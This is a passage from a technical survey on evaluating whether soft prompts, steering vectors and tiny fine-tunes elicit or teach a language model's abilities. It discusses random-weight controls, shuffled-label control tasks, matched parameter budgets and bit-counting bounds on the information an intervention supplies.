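The mixture of fixed vectors in the equation can approximate many functions if it has enough vectors. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove that a soft prompt can make a random transformer approximate any function in a wide class. Earlier universality proofs, including one by Petrov et al., relied instead on particular weights that training might never produce.

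The transformer has an embedding, one single-head attention layer, and an output layer, all with random Gaussian weights, but no feed-forward network. A question is a single point $x$ on a smooth, bounded surface, and the answer is one number. The function from questions to answers must be Hölder continuous, which roughly means that nearby points have similar answers.

The prompt imitates a standard statistical method, the Nadaraya–Watson kernel estimator. Given $n$ example points $x_i$ with answers $y_i$, the method predicts a weighted average of the known answers:

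$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}\,y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}}$$

Examples close to $x$ count most, and the bandwidth $h$ determines how quickly the weights fall with distance. Attention also computes a weighted average with exponential weights, so Hsu and Lai can match the two term by term:

1. They assign one soft-prompt vector $p_i$ to each example.
2. They choose $p_i$ so that its attention score for the question is $x^\top x_i/h^2 - \|x_i\|^2/2h^2$. This is the kernel's exponent without the term $-\|x\|^2/2h^2$, which is the same for every example and cancels.
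3. They also require the network to read out $y_i$ from $p_i$.
4. They add a constant $\beta$ to every prompt vector's score. This shrinks the relative weight of the question's attention to itself by a factor of $e^{-\beta}$, leaving almost only the examples.

For inputs with $d_{\text{in}}$ coordinates, these conditions give $d_{\text{in}}+2$ linear equations for each prompt vector. If the weights are random and the hidden states are wide enough, the equations have a solution with probability one.

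Ignoring logarithmic factors, the average squared error falls with prompt length as

$$\text{error} \sim n^{-2a/(2a+d)}$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the surface and $a$, between 0 and 1, measures the function's smoothness. For a smooth function on a two-dimensional surface, halving the error takes four times as many prompt vectors. In ten dimensions, it takes 64 times as many. The vectors also have to grow in size as the prompt gets longer.

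The ability here is clearly taught, because each soft-prompt vector stores one labelled example and the network only averages them. Success with a soft prompt can't by itself be evidence of pretrained ability, since a long enough prompt could succeed without any pretraining. Twenty vectors would store only twenty examples this way, though Hsu and Lai leave open whether a more efficient prompt could succeed with fewer vectors.

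The proof also has little bearing on questions in ordinary language. It relies on similar inputs having similar answers, but in a random network the hidden states for two phrasings of the same question need not be close together, so averaging over stored examples may not help with a new phrasing.

### What exists and what gradient descent finds

An evaluator's optimiser may fail to find a working prompt even when one exists. Hsu and Lai compared their constructed prompts with prompts trained by gradient descent, using a function defined on the surface of a sphere. When only the attention weights were random, the trained prompts improved slightly faster with length than the constructed ones. When the embedding and output layers were random too, training the prompts achieved nothing meaningful, while the constructed prompts still worked almost exactly as well as the kernel estimator. Hsu and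 Lai attribute the training failure to the scale of the random weights, which made the attention scores too large for gradient descent to handle.

A low score on a random-weight control therefore applies only to the optimiser and weight scale that the evaluator tried, as with Englert and Lazić's untrained image classifiers. An existence proof has the opposite weakness, because it may rely on a prompt that no practical search would find, and such a prompt can't explain a gain that an evaluator observed.

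### Maps that do the work themselves

Researchers run into the same problem when they use learned interventions to test which algorithm a network follows. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a method in which a researcher proposes an algorithm with an intermediate variable and trains an "alignment map" that translates hidden states into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the variable. The researcher copies those coordinates from one input's hidden state into another's, translates back, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy.

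Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm can be mapped onto any network that solves the task if there is no limit on the map's complexity. One assumption is that the hidden states preserve all the information in the input. The map may be severely overfitted, so the proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data.

Experiments show that it can be easy to learn a map that fits an algorithm to a network, even when the network can't do the task. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should answer "Juana". The algorithm first works out the order in which the names occur. With a flexible non-linear map, it fitted randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters, with perfect accuracy on held-out examples. The largest model began to solve the task only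 after about 3,000 training steps. With linear maps, accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own and came close to perfect only on the fully trained model.

The flexible map presumably did much of the computation itself. A latent perturbation could do the same if a trained network calculates it separately for each question. A fixed steering vector can't, because it is the same for every question, although it can still redirect computation in later layers. The more computation an intervention performs before the frozen model receives its output, the less evidence its success provides about that model. Running the intervention on a model with random weights is a good test of whether it is too powerful, as the contrast between linear and non-linear maps shows.

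### Tasks on which the control is informative

A random-weight control is most useful when a random network could plausibly do well, because a high score would show that the gain needs no pretrained ability. If a random network would almost certainly fail regardless of what caused the pretrained model's gain, its failure is only weak evidence about the source of that gain.

| Kind of task | What a random network can reach | How to interpret the control |
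|---|---|---|
| Classification with few labels | The most common answers and simple word patterns | A high score shows how much the fitting data can explain |
| Copying, counting or arithmetic with a small vocabulary | Up to 100% with trained embeddings | A low score with a soft prompt is weak evidence, so train the embeddings too |
| Recalling many unrelated facts | Little beyond the fitting data and its patterns | A gain on new, unpredictable facts probably comes from pretraining |
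| Multi-step problems in ordinary language | Close to zero | A low score is expected either way, so use an early checkpoint |

Training a random network's embeddings gives it more freedom than a twenty-vector soft prompt gives the pretrained model, so the evaluator shouldn't subtract the random network's score from the pretrained model's gain. The random network is more useful as a stress test. If it learns the task from the same data, the data is enough to teach the task, and the evaluator needs other evidence that the pretrained model already had the ability. If it fails even though its optimiser works on simpler tasks, the soft prompt is less likely to have taught the task without relying on pretrained parts.

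## Shuffled labels and control tasks for steering and soft prompts

An evaluator can keep the pretrained network, rather than replace it, and scramble the answers used to fit the intervention. The model still has all its abilities, but the fitting data no longer pairs questions with correct answers.

### Two ways to scramble the answers

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 four-option questions on 40 topics and fits a soft prompt to them.

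In an example-by-example shuffle, the evaluator randomly reassigns the 1,000 correct letters among the questions. This keeps each letter's frequency the same but removes any relation between a question and its letter. The soft prompt can fit the shuffled letters only by memorising individual questions, so its accuracy on the questions it was fitted on shows how much it can memorise. On new questions with shuffled letters, it will score at chance however much it memorised.

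A consistent random rule assigns one randomly drawn letter to each topic, so the answer to every chemistry question might be B and to every history question D. The soft prompt can learn this rule and apply it to new questions on the same topics. This control is the closest equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's control task. If the soft prompt learns the rule well, a high score on the real task is weaker evidence that the model already had the ability.

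The evaluator also has to choose which answers to score against:

| Soft prompt fitted to | Scored on | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled answers | Fitting questions, shuffled answers | The prompt can memorise examples |
| Shuffled answers | New questions, real answers | The gain doesn't need correct answers |
| Consistent random rule | New questions, the rule's answers | The prompt can teach the network a new rule |

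A rule with 40 topics may be much easier to learn than the real task, or harder. The evaluator can adjust the difficulty by changing the number of question types, for instance by giving each combination of topic and opening word its own letter.

Related examples must get the same shuffled label. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), which tests models of brain recordings, shuffles diagnoses between participants and copies each new diagnosis to all of that participant's recordings. Similarly, ten rewordings of one question should share a shuffled answer letter. If each rewording got its own letter, the control would be harder to fit than the real task.

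One shuffle is rarely enough. The EEG protocol refits its classifier on 100 shuffles. One model scored 0.670 at distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia with the real labels and 0.517 on average with shuffled ones, where 0.5 is guessing. The reported p-value of 0.099 implies that nine of the 100 shuffles did at least as well as the real labels. A single shuffle would probably have missed this and made the result look like a clear success. Refitting a soft prompt 100 times may take too much compute, but even 20 shuffles give some idea of the spread.

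### Scrambling a steering vector

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a common way to build a steering vector from contrasting pairs. Each pair contains the same question twice, once with an answer that matches the target behaviour and once with an answer that doesn't. The vector is the average difference in activations:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i, \qquad d_i = h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}$$

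To scramble it, the evaluator randomly swaps the two answers in some pairs, which reverses the sign of those differences:

$$v_{\text{shuffled}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\, d_i, \qquad s_i \in \{+1,-1\}$$

Shuffling the labels makes most of the differences cancel, so the shuffled vector is much shorter than the real one. The evaluator should rescale it to the same length, because a short vector would have little effect whatever its direction.

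Rescaling can also undo the shuffle. Suppose all 100 pairs have the same difference $d$, and coin flips swap 46 of them and leave 54 as they were. The average is then $0.08d$, and rescaling turns it back into $d$. Swapping exactly half the pairs prevents this, because whatever they share then cancels. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) uses a similar condition when it trains a model on another model's choices between words. Its stricter control changes the choice on half the prompts but keeps the overall collection of chosen words the same, so word frequency can't explain the gain.

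Rescaling the shuffled-label vector may explain why it worked as well as the real one in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026). They studied a small Llama model that answered "entailment" to every logic question, even when the correct answer was "contradiction". They subtracted its average activations on failures from those on successes and added the result at a late layer, which raised accuracy on contradictions from 0 to 100%. When they shuffled the success and failure labels, the resulting vector also scored 100%, whereas random vectors of the same length changed nothing.

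Yuan and Vlachos explain that success coincided almost perfectly with one label, so the shuffled vector still pointed along the direction that separates the labels. But a thorough shuffle should leave no systematic difference between the two groups. They rescaled the vector to a fixed length, which probably magnified a small component left along that direction. In any case, the 100% result did not depend on knowing which answers were right.

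Their other checks also suggest that the vector changed the model's preferred label rather than its reasoning:

- Adding it on entailment questions, which the model already handled well, reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%.
- Adding a constant to the model's score for the label word gave exactly the same accuracy as steering on three other reasoning tests.
- Steering only at the final label produced the full gain, while steering only during the reasoning before it produced none.

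Yuan and Vlachos's results are not entirely consistent. They write that no steering strength fixes contradictions without ruining entailment, but they also report 100% accuracy on the full test at several lower strengths.

A check that needs less compute keeps the fitted vector and changes the answer letters at test time. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions about social behaviour in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected", then reassigned the letters. A vector that carries the meaning "expected" should favour whichever letter now stands for it. Across four models, the vectors favoured the old letters more strongly than the meanings under all five reassignments. After subtracting the effect of random vectors, the shift in log-probability was 3.0 to 4.1 for the old letters and −1.0 to 2.2 for the meanings. But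 on another dataset of social judgements, the vectors mostly followed the meaning, so evaluators have to run this check on each task.

### Scrambling free text

For open-ended tasks, the evaluator can shuffle whole answers among the examples. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) does this with ten worked examples of English-to-Spanish translation, pairing the same inputs with the wrong outputs, so "dog" might go with "gato" and "cat" with "perro". The prompt still shows the language, the vocabulary and the format, but no longer the correct translations.

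An evaluator fitting a soft prompt could use a false dictionary in the same way. If "dog" always becomes "gato", the soft prompt can learn the rule, and the evaluator can test the prompt on new sentences that contain the same words. For longer answers, the rule could pair topics, so that every gardening question gets advice about car repair. The scoring program checks whether a reply is about the assigned topic.

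Reassigned text can still teach the model. If the evaluator pairs each mathematics problem with the worked solution to another, the solutions still demonstrate valid methods and a useful layout. A gain after this shuffle could therefore include taught content, which is much less likely with shuffled letters. A stricter control would remove the working and reassign only the final numbers.

### CausalGym

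*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) applied control tasks to learned interventions on activations. Its benchmark has 29 tasks, most of them about grammar. For example, a model should continue "The author near the senators" with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are".

The intervention runs the model on both sentences. It then takes the part of the hidden state that lies along one direction $a$ in the source sentence $s$, and copies it into the base sentence $b$:

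$$f^{*}(b,s) = f(b) + \big[(f(s)-f(b))\cdot a\big]\,a$$

If $a$ tracks whether the subject is singular or plural, the model should now continue the first sentence with "are". Arora and colleagues measure the effect as the change in the log odds of "are" over "is", so zero means no effect.

The paper compared several ways to find the direction $a$. Distributed alignment search (DAS) optimises it by gradient descent until the model produces the desired word. Simpler methods use the weights of a linear probe, or the difference between the average hidden states for the two kinds of sentence. For each task, each method had 400 examples for fitting and 100 for testing.

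The control task replaces the correct words with arbitrary ones. In a task about gender, "he" becomes "dog" and "she" becomes "give", but the sentences stay in the same two groups. Selectivity is the effect on the real words minus the effect on the arbitrary ones. These are the averages for the smallest and largest Pythia models they tested:

| Method | Effect, 14M | Selectivity, 14M | Effect, 6.9B | Selectivity, 6.9B |
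|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 3.94 | 1.84 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 1.16 | 1.38 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 1.04 | 1.24 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

On the largest model, DAS had almost three times the effect of the probe, but about three-quarters of that effect remained when the target outputs were "dog" and "give". The probe was more selective than DAS on every model with at least 160 million parameters. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the model's outputs during fitting.

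The comparison penalizes DAS more than the other methods because DAS fits a new direction to "dog" and "give". The probe only learns to separate the two groups, which haven't changed, so it can't adapt to the new words. The control therefore mainly measures how easily a method can attach new outputs to a distinction the model already represents. To test whether a method can teach a new distinction, an evaluator would also have to regroup the sentences at random, for instance by giving each noun its own arbitrary word.

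### Removing one shortcut

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* used an "origin" control, as well as the within-position shuffle described earlier, to check that its probes did not just detect position. The origin control gives all states at the same position one random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising position. Mean selectivity was 0.221 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.197 for Qwen 2.5 7B against the origin control, compared with 0.284 and 0.263 against the within-position control.

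The same study also tests an intervention, but it runs these control tasks only on the probes. For each question, the study copies reasoning states into a direct-answer run to find which ones lead to the right answer. It averages those states, subtracts half the average of those that don't, and rotates the model's last hidden state towards the result before the model answers. Mean accuracy over 25 tasks rose from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen.

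Building these directions requires the correct answer to each question, so they may just give the model the answer, which takes only one bit for a yes-or-no question. A direction averaged over all of a task's questions did not improve accuracy overall (the mean was 46% for Llama and 50% for Qwen), which also suggests that the directions did not activate a general skill.

A control task for this intervention would assign each question a random wrong answer and build the direction from states that lead to it. If the model then gave the assigned answer about as often as it gives the right one in the real run, the direction would mostly encode the answer. Existing results hint at this outcome. On yes-or-no puzzles about who is lying, rotating Llama's state towards the average successful state gave 92% accuracy, and towards the average unsuccessful state, 8%. Some of the replies marked wrong in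 the second case may have been unreadable, since the study counts those as wrong, but the method appears to be about as good at producing wrong answers as right ones.

### Gains that survive random labels and rewards

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) replaced the labels of worked examples in prompts with random ones. Accuracy fell only slightly on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks, so the prompts can't have taught those models much about which text goes with which label. The examples helped mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format. Even random English words as labels worked better than no labels.

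Random rewards give a similar result in reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights by rewarding some of its outputs. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, while rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. The random rewards can't have taught the model any mathematics, because they carry no information about it.

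One explanation is that training strengthened the model's existing habit of reasoning by writing code. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the model did this in about 65% of its answers before training and over 90% afterwards, and that accuracy rose along with the use of code.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the drift under random rewards to clipping, a rule that limits how much each update can change an output's probability relative to its old value. With a 20% limit, an output with a probability of 90% can rise to 100%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Random updates therefore tend to favour what the model already does often, rather than cancel out over many updates.

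Part of the gain also reflects a weak starting point. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same researchers report that Qwen scored 19.4% better on MATH-500 with a "spurious" prompt alone than with its default prompt. They also found that the gains from spurious rewards did not carry over to other models. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat worked examples or step-by-step prompting on the original model before anyone claims that it improved reasoning.

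Other researchers suspect contamination, meaning that test problems were in Qwen's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) makes this argument. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training activates memorised answers, but it counts questions that go from wrong to right as leaked, which assumes part of its conclusion. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found no overlap between its own training problems and Qwen's listed sources, and concludes that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are.

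These explanations differ on what the model had before training, but none requires that the rewards taught it mathematics. Because the model may have memorised answers without being able to solve the problems, an evaluator should repeat the test with problems written after the model's training.

*TR-ICRL* (2026) keeps the weights of Qwen2.5-7B frozen and puts messages about rewards into the prompt while the model works on a problem. Spurious messages helped less than the method's own reward signal but still beat the plain baseline. The proposed explanation is that on hard questions, telling the model it was wrong leads it to reconsider an answer that really was wrong.

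A gain that remains with random letters or rewards points to format, extra attempts or existing habits rather than taught content. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, the gain over random rewards is 7.7 points, but much of the other 21.4 points may be elicited ability too.

### Crossing the task with the model

As Li and colleagues' prefix showed, a pretrained network can be much better than a random one at learning even an arbitrary rule. An evaluator can allow for this by fitting the intervention in all four combinations of pretrained or random-weight model and real or control task. In this invented example, a soft prompt answers new four-option questions, and the control task gives each topic a random letter:

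| | Real task | Control task |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 40% → 62% (+22) | 25% → 33% (+8) |
| Random-weight model | 25% → 29% (+4) | 25% → 27% (+2) |

The quantity of interest is the interaction, which is how much more the real task gains over the control task in the pretrained model than in the random one:

$$\text{interaction} = (G_{\text{pre, real}} - G_{\text{pre, control}}) - (G_{\text{rand, real}} - G_{\text{rand, control}})$$

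The result here is (22 − 8) − (4 − 2) = 12 points. Subtracting the 8 points removes what the soft prompt can teach the pretrained network about an arbitrary rule. The 2-point difference in the random model estimates how much a network can gain from regularities in the real data without pretraining. The remaining 12 points depend on both the pretrained model and the real task.

Using final scores instead of gains would give (62 − 33) − (29 − 27) = 27 points. The extra 15 points are how far the frozen model scored above chance before the evaluator did anything.

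Li and colleagues' part-of-speech results already cover all four cells. For their prefix, the interaction in final scores is (94.3 − 74.5) − (13.1 − 7.7) = 14.4 points.

Random-weight controls need to be tested on new inputs. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used a more flexible version of DAS to study how Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, decides whether a price falls within a given range. They also ran it on a randomly initialised network of the same size. On the random network, the intervention produced the predicted answer 0% to 69% of the time, depending on the position in the text, while always giving the most common answer would score 66%. The intervention could also make the random network say "dog" and "give", but the score fell to 0% when they changed the prompts or moved the fitted intervention to another random network. On Alpaca, an intervention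 fitted to one price range still scored 95% on a new one.

The interaction is noisy because it combines the errors of four fits. With 500 test questions per cell, sampling alone gives the 12 points in the example a standard error of about four points, and variation between shuffles and random seeds adds to that. If both random-weight fits stay at chance, the interaction is the pretrained model's gain on the real task minus its gain on the control task. However, those two fits would also stay at chance if the optimiser had failed.

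Even a large and reliable interaction can include taught ability. Pretraining gives a model features that suit real questions, so it may learn a meaningful rule from the fitting data much faster than an arbitrary one. For example, a model that has never classified poems by metre may learn to do that more easily than it learns to match poets with randomly assigned letters, because it already represents rhythm and stress.

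## Matching parameter budgets and counting the information supplied

A control baseline is fair only if it gets the same resources as the real intervention. Suppose an evaluator tries 50 combinations of learning rate and random seed for the real soft prompt and keeps the best, but fits the shuffled-answer prompt only once. The real prompt may score higher through selection alone. On a 500-question test, a score of 40% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. If the 50 runs were equally good and made independent errors, the best would score about five points above their average. In practice the runs tend to miss the same questions, which shrinks this advantage, but it still inflates the net gain.

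### What to match

| Resource | How to match it | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable numbers | Same count, at the same layers and positions | The larger intervention can store more |
| Precision | Same number format | One condition gets more bits per number |
| Data | Same number of examples and same mix of answers | One condition can learn answer frequencies that the other never saw |
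| Optimisation steps | Same number, plus a longer run of the control | A control that learns slowly looks weak |
| Hyperparameter search | Same number of settings and seeds, compared on the same development questions | Selection favours the condition with more tries |
| Attempts at test time | Same number of sampled answers per question | Extra guesses count as a gain |

The evaluator should give each intervention the same learning-rate search rather than the same learning rate, because the best rate changes with the size of the intervention. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tried seven learning rates at every size and compared the sizes at their best rates, averaged over three random seeds.

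Optimisation steps are harder to match. A network usually takes longer to learn shuffled answers than real ones, so stopping both runs after 500 steps can make the control look weaker than it is. The evaluator can report the control's results both at the same number of steps and after its error on the fitting data stops falling.

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) compared two almost fully matched methods for setting one to eight trainable parameters in a language model. The first, GRPO, is a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that follows gradients. The second, Bayesian optimisation, tries some values, estimates how the score depends on them, and uses the estimate to pick the next values. For each seed, both methods used the same fixed random matrices. They also trained on the same mathematics problems and generated the same number of solutions. The Bayesian search could try only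 values that GRPO could have reached in its training steps.

With two parameters, Bayesian optimisation still scored 4.9 points higher than GRPO for Qwen2.5-7B on sampled answers to GSM8K, the school mathematics test. For four models outside the Qwen family, its lead was 0.3 points or less. So two runs with the same parameters and data can differ in how well the optimiser uses them. Some budgets also conflict. The Bayesian search needed about 30% of GRPO's computation, so matching computation would have allowed it roughly three times as many solutions.

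### Sixteen bits a number

The size of an intervention limits how much it can have taught the model. Evaluators usually store each number in 16 bits, which gives a quick upper bound:

| Intervention | Numbers | Bits | Four-option answers that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirteen trained parameters | 13 | 208 | 104 |
| One steering vector | 4,096 | 65,536 | 32,768 |
| Twenty soft-prompt vectors | 81,920 | 1,310,720 | 655,360 |

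A four-option answer takes two bits, so the answers to 1,000 questions take 2,000 bits. A single steering vector can nominally hold 32 times that much. An intervention could therefore contain memorised answers even if it is tiny compared with the model's billions of weights.

Suppose the running example has 1,000 questions. The score rises from 40% to 62% if the intervention supplies the answers to 367 of them and the model does as well as before on the rest. Those answers take 734 bits, at two bits each. Thirteen parameters can store only 104 answers, which would raise the score by about six points.

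Some codes are more efficient than storing answers one at a time, though. Thirteen 16-bit numbers have $2^{208}$ possible settings. If each setting produced a different random answer sheet, the best sheet would get almost half of the 1,000 questions right, compared with a quarter for a typical one. No optimiser could search that many sheets, but in principle 208 bits could be enough for a large gain from fitting the test itself.

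By the same reasoning, choosing the best of $N$ runs supplies up to $\log_2 N$ bits, which is 5.6 bits for 50 runs and about 10 for 1,000. If the evaluator chooses by test score, all of those bits go into fitting the test, so even 5.6 bits, though few next to 65,536, can account for the five points in the opening example. Choosing by score on separate development questions avoids this.

Evaluators also make choices by hand, such as which layer to steer or how to word the prompt. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) estimates how far a method has overfitted its test data by counting the bits in a written description of the method, at one bit per character or ten bits per word from a restricted vocabulary. At ten bits per word, a 60-word description of hand-tuned choices comes to 600 bits, almost three times the total for thirteen parameters.

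The fitting data also limits how much information an intervention can supply, often much more tightly than the intervention's size does. A soft prompt can't pass on more information about the answers than its fitting data contained. If the evaluator fits 1.3 million bits of soft prompt to 1,000 four-option questions, the answers supply at most 2,000 bits. Yu and colleagues fitted their latent perturbation without any correct answers, so answers supplied no information, even though the perturbation has thousands of adjustable numbers for each question.

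If an intervention adapts to each question, the information it supplies must be counted separately for each question. In the experiment by Venhoff and colleagues, the thinking model's choices of when to steer and which vector to use also carry information. Suppose it chooses among 15 vectors and steers 8% of the tokens in a 1,000-token solution. Recording where it steered takes about 400 bits and recording which vectors it used takes about 310, so it could pass on roughly 700 bits per problem. A whole-number answer below 1,000 takes only 10 bits. The thinking model probably uses very little of the 700 bits to send answers, but the small number of vectors isn't evidence of that.

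### How much a vector really holds

An intervention's nominal capacity is sixteen bits per number, but real interventions hold much less. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much text a single input vector can carry. They placed one trainable vector in front of a text, kept the model frozen, and optimised the vector until the model predicted the text from it. They counted a text as stored if the model predicted more than 99% of its tokens correctly when given the correct preceding tokens.

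In theory, a vector of $d$ numbers at $b$ bits each can specify at most

$$L \le \frac{d \times b}{\log_2 |\mathcal{V}|}$$

tokens, where $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 4,096 numbers and about 128,000 tokens, the limit is roughly 3,860. Kuratov and colleagues reached 1,568 tokens on passages from books.

The model can predict much of an ordinary passage without help, so they also measured information gain, which is the number of bits the vector saves when the model encodes the text:

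| Text given to Llama 3.1 8B | Longest text stored, in tokens | Average information gain, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 1,568 | 4,866 |
| Fan fiction from after October 2024 | 1,568 | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 | 4,541 |

The model can't have seen the fan fiction or the random words in training, yet the information gain on them is nearly the same as on books. The vector must therefore have stored the text itself. On books, it stored about 1.2 bits per number, or 7% of its nominal capacity.

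Even 4,866 bits is more than twice what is needed to store the answers to 1,000 four-option questions. A soft prompt may not be able to use all of this capacity on a test, because reciting a fixed text in order is probably easier than finding the right answer to whichever question comes up. But Kuratov and colleagues found that capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors, with Llama 3.2 1B storing 512 tokens in one vector and 7,168 in sixteen. At that rate, twenty vectors in the 8B model would hold somewhat under 100,000 bits.

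Capacity also depends on the model that receives the vector. One vector could store 160 tokens of book text for Pythia-1.4B and 512 for Llama 3.2 1B, although the vectors are the same length. Kuratov and colleagues link this difference to pretraining quality. An evaluator who fits soft prompts of the same size to a pretrained model and a random-weight model therefore matches the number of parameters but not the information they can carry. The random-weight control may look weak partly for that reason.

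Light fine-tuning of the weights gives similar numbers. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) trained LoRA adapters on random sequences that each contained 704 bits of randomness. It counted a sequence's information as stored only once the model could encode the sequence in fewer than 704 bits. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the adapter stored 2.00 bits per parameter. This is a lower bound, because training was short and the largest dataset gave the highest value.

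On the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, the largest dataset gave a reading of zero, even though the number of bits the model needed to predict random sequences it had never seen fell from 1,068 to about 840. The adapter had learned what random tokens look like in general without memorising any particular sequence. The same effect may explain some of the information gain that Kuratov and colleagues measured on random words, since a vector that only made unrelated words more probable would also save bits.

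An evaluator can measure how many bits an intervention needs by compressing it and repeating the test. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this for LoRA adapters on models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, compressing them to one bit per value and below without retraining. It reports the size of the saved file, including everything needed to decode it. It also finds that how closely the compressed numbers match the originals doesn't reliably predict whether an adapter keeps its behaviour, so the evaluator has to rerun the test after each compression. For a steering vector, the simplest version keeps only the sign of each number and one overall scale. If the gain survives, 4,112 bits were enough to produce it, instead of 65,536.

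### Recovering most of a gap with very few parameters

Several experiments have looked for the smallest change that makes a model good at a task. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, fine-tuned randomly chosen parameters and measured how much of the gap to full fine-tuning they closed:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{S_n - S_{\text{pretrained}}}{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{pretrained}}}$$

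Here $S_n$ is the score after training $n$ parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted the relationship across task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families.

At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 1,600 bits. Choosing them at random adds almost nothing to this count, because a fixed random seed determines which parameters to train. If an evaluator instead picked the best 100 out of 7 billion, specifying them would take about 2,700 more bits.

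The paper treats its parameter counts as upper bounds on the number needed for a given score, since a better choice of parameters might reach it with fewer. It proposes that each parameter helps encode how to reach knowledge the model already has, and describes the results as a potential way to distinguish elicitation from teaching. That caution seems right, because a smooth curve has no obvious point at which elicitation ends, and recovering half the gap does not show that half the ability was latent. If a model scores 40% before fine-tuning and 80% after it, and 20 of the 40 points gained come from answer format, 100 parameters could recover half the gap by fixing only the format.

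Morris and colleagues went further and trained a single number. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes the weights, so it is not a white-box intervention in the sense used here, but it shows how little information a large gain can require. To each weight matrix $W$ it adds a change $\Delta W$, built from a small mixing matrix $M$:

$$\Delta W = U\,\Sigma\,M\,V^\top, \qquad M = v_1P_1 + \dots + v_uP_u$$

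$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from a singular value decomposition of $W$, which identifies the directions in which $W$ has its largest effects. Morris and colleagues kept two of these directions in their main experiments. Each $P_i$ is a small random matrix that stays fixed, and training adjusts only the numbers $v_1$ to $v_u$. Many weight matrices can share these numbers, so 13 numbers can change the whole network.

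Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on the 7,500 problems in GSM8K. With 13 trainable parameters, reinforcement learning reached 91% and supervised training on worked solutions reached 83%. With 120, the scores were 95% and 84%.

The paper reports two baseline scores for the untrained model, 76% in the text and 88.2% in a table of results, and the size of these gains depends on which one is correct. Measured from 76%, reinforcement learning with 13 parameters gains 15 points and supervised training gains 7. Measured from 88.2%, reinforcement learning would gain 2.8 points and supervised training would lose 5.2. Either way, reinforcement learning scores 8 points higher than supervised training.

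The 88.2% comes from another group's paper, so different prompts or scoring might explain the discrepancy. A mistake is also possible, since 76.0% is the table's baseline for the smaller 3B model. If the prompt is responsible, up to 12 of the 15 points could come from how the evaluator asked the question. The remedy is to run the unmodified model with the same prompt and scoring program as the trained one.

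The table shows larger gains on harder tests after training on harder problems. Training 13 parameters raised the score from 64.6% to 74.6% on MATH-500 and from 30.0% to 54.5% on AMC23, a set of competition problems. Averaged over six tests, 13 parameters recovered about two-thirds of the gap to full fine-tuning, and 196 recovered 87%. These baselines also come from the other group, so the same doubt applies to them.

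Morris and colleagues explain the advantage of reinforcement learning by how much information the model must absorb under each method. A worked solution contains many details that don't matter for getting the answer right, and supervised training teaches the model to reproduce all of them. A reward of right or wrong supplies at most one bit per attempt, all of it about the answer. Three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each, supply at most 90,000 bits, of which the 13 parameters can store 208. *Bits That Count* estimates the most predictive information that a given number of parameters can absorb from data, and uses this estimate to predict when LoRA will fall behind full fine-tuning.

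A small bit count does guarantee one useful thing. If an intervention has $b$ bits and gets a certain share of $n$ fitting questions right, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its accuracy on new questions from the same source is lower by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

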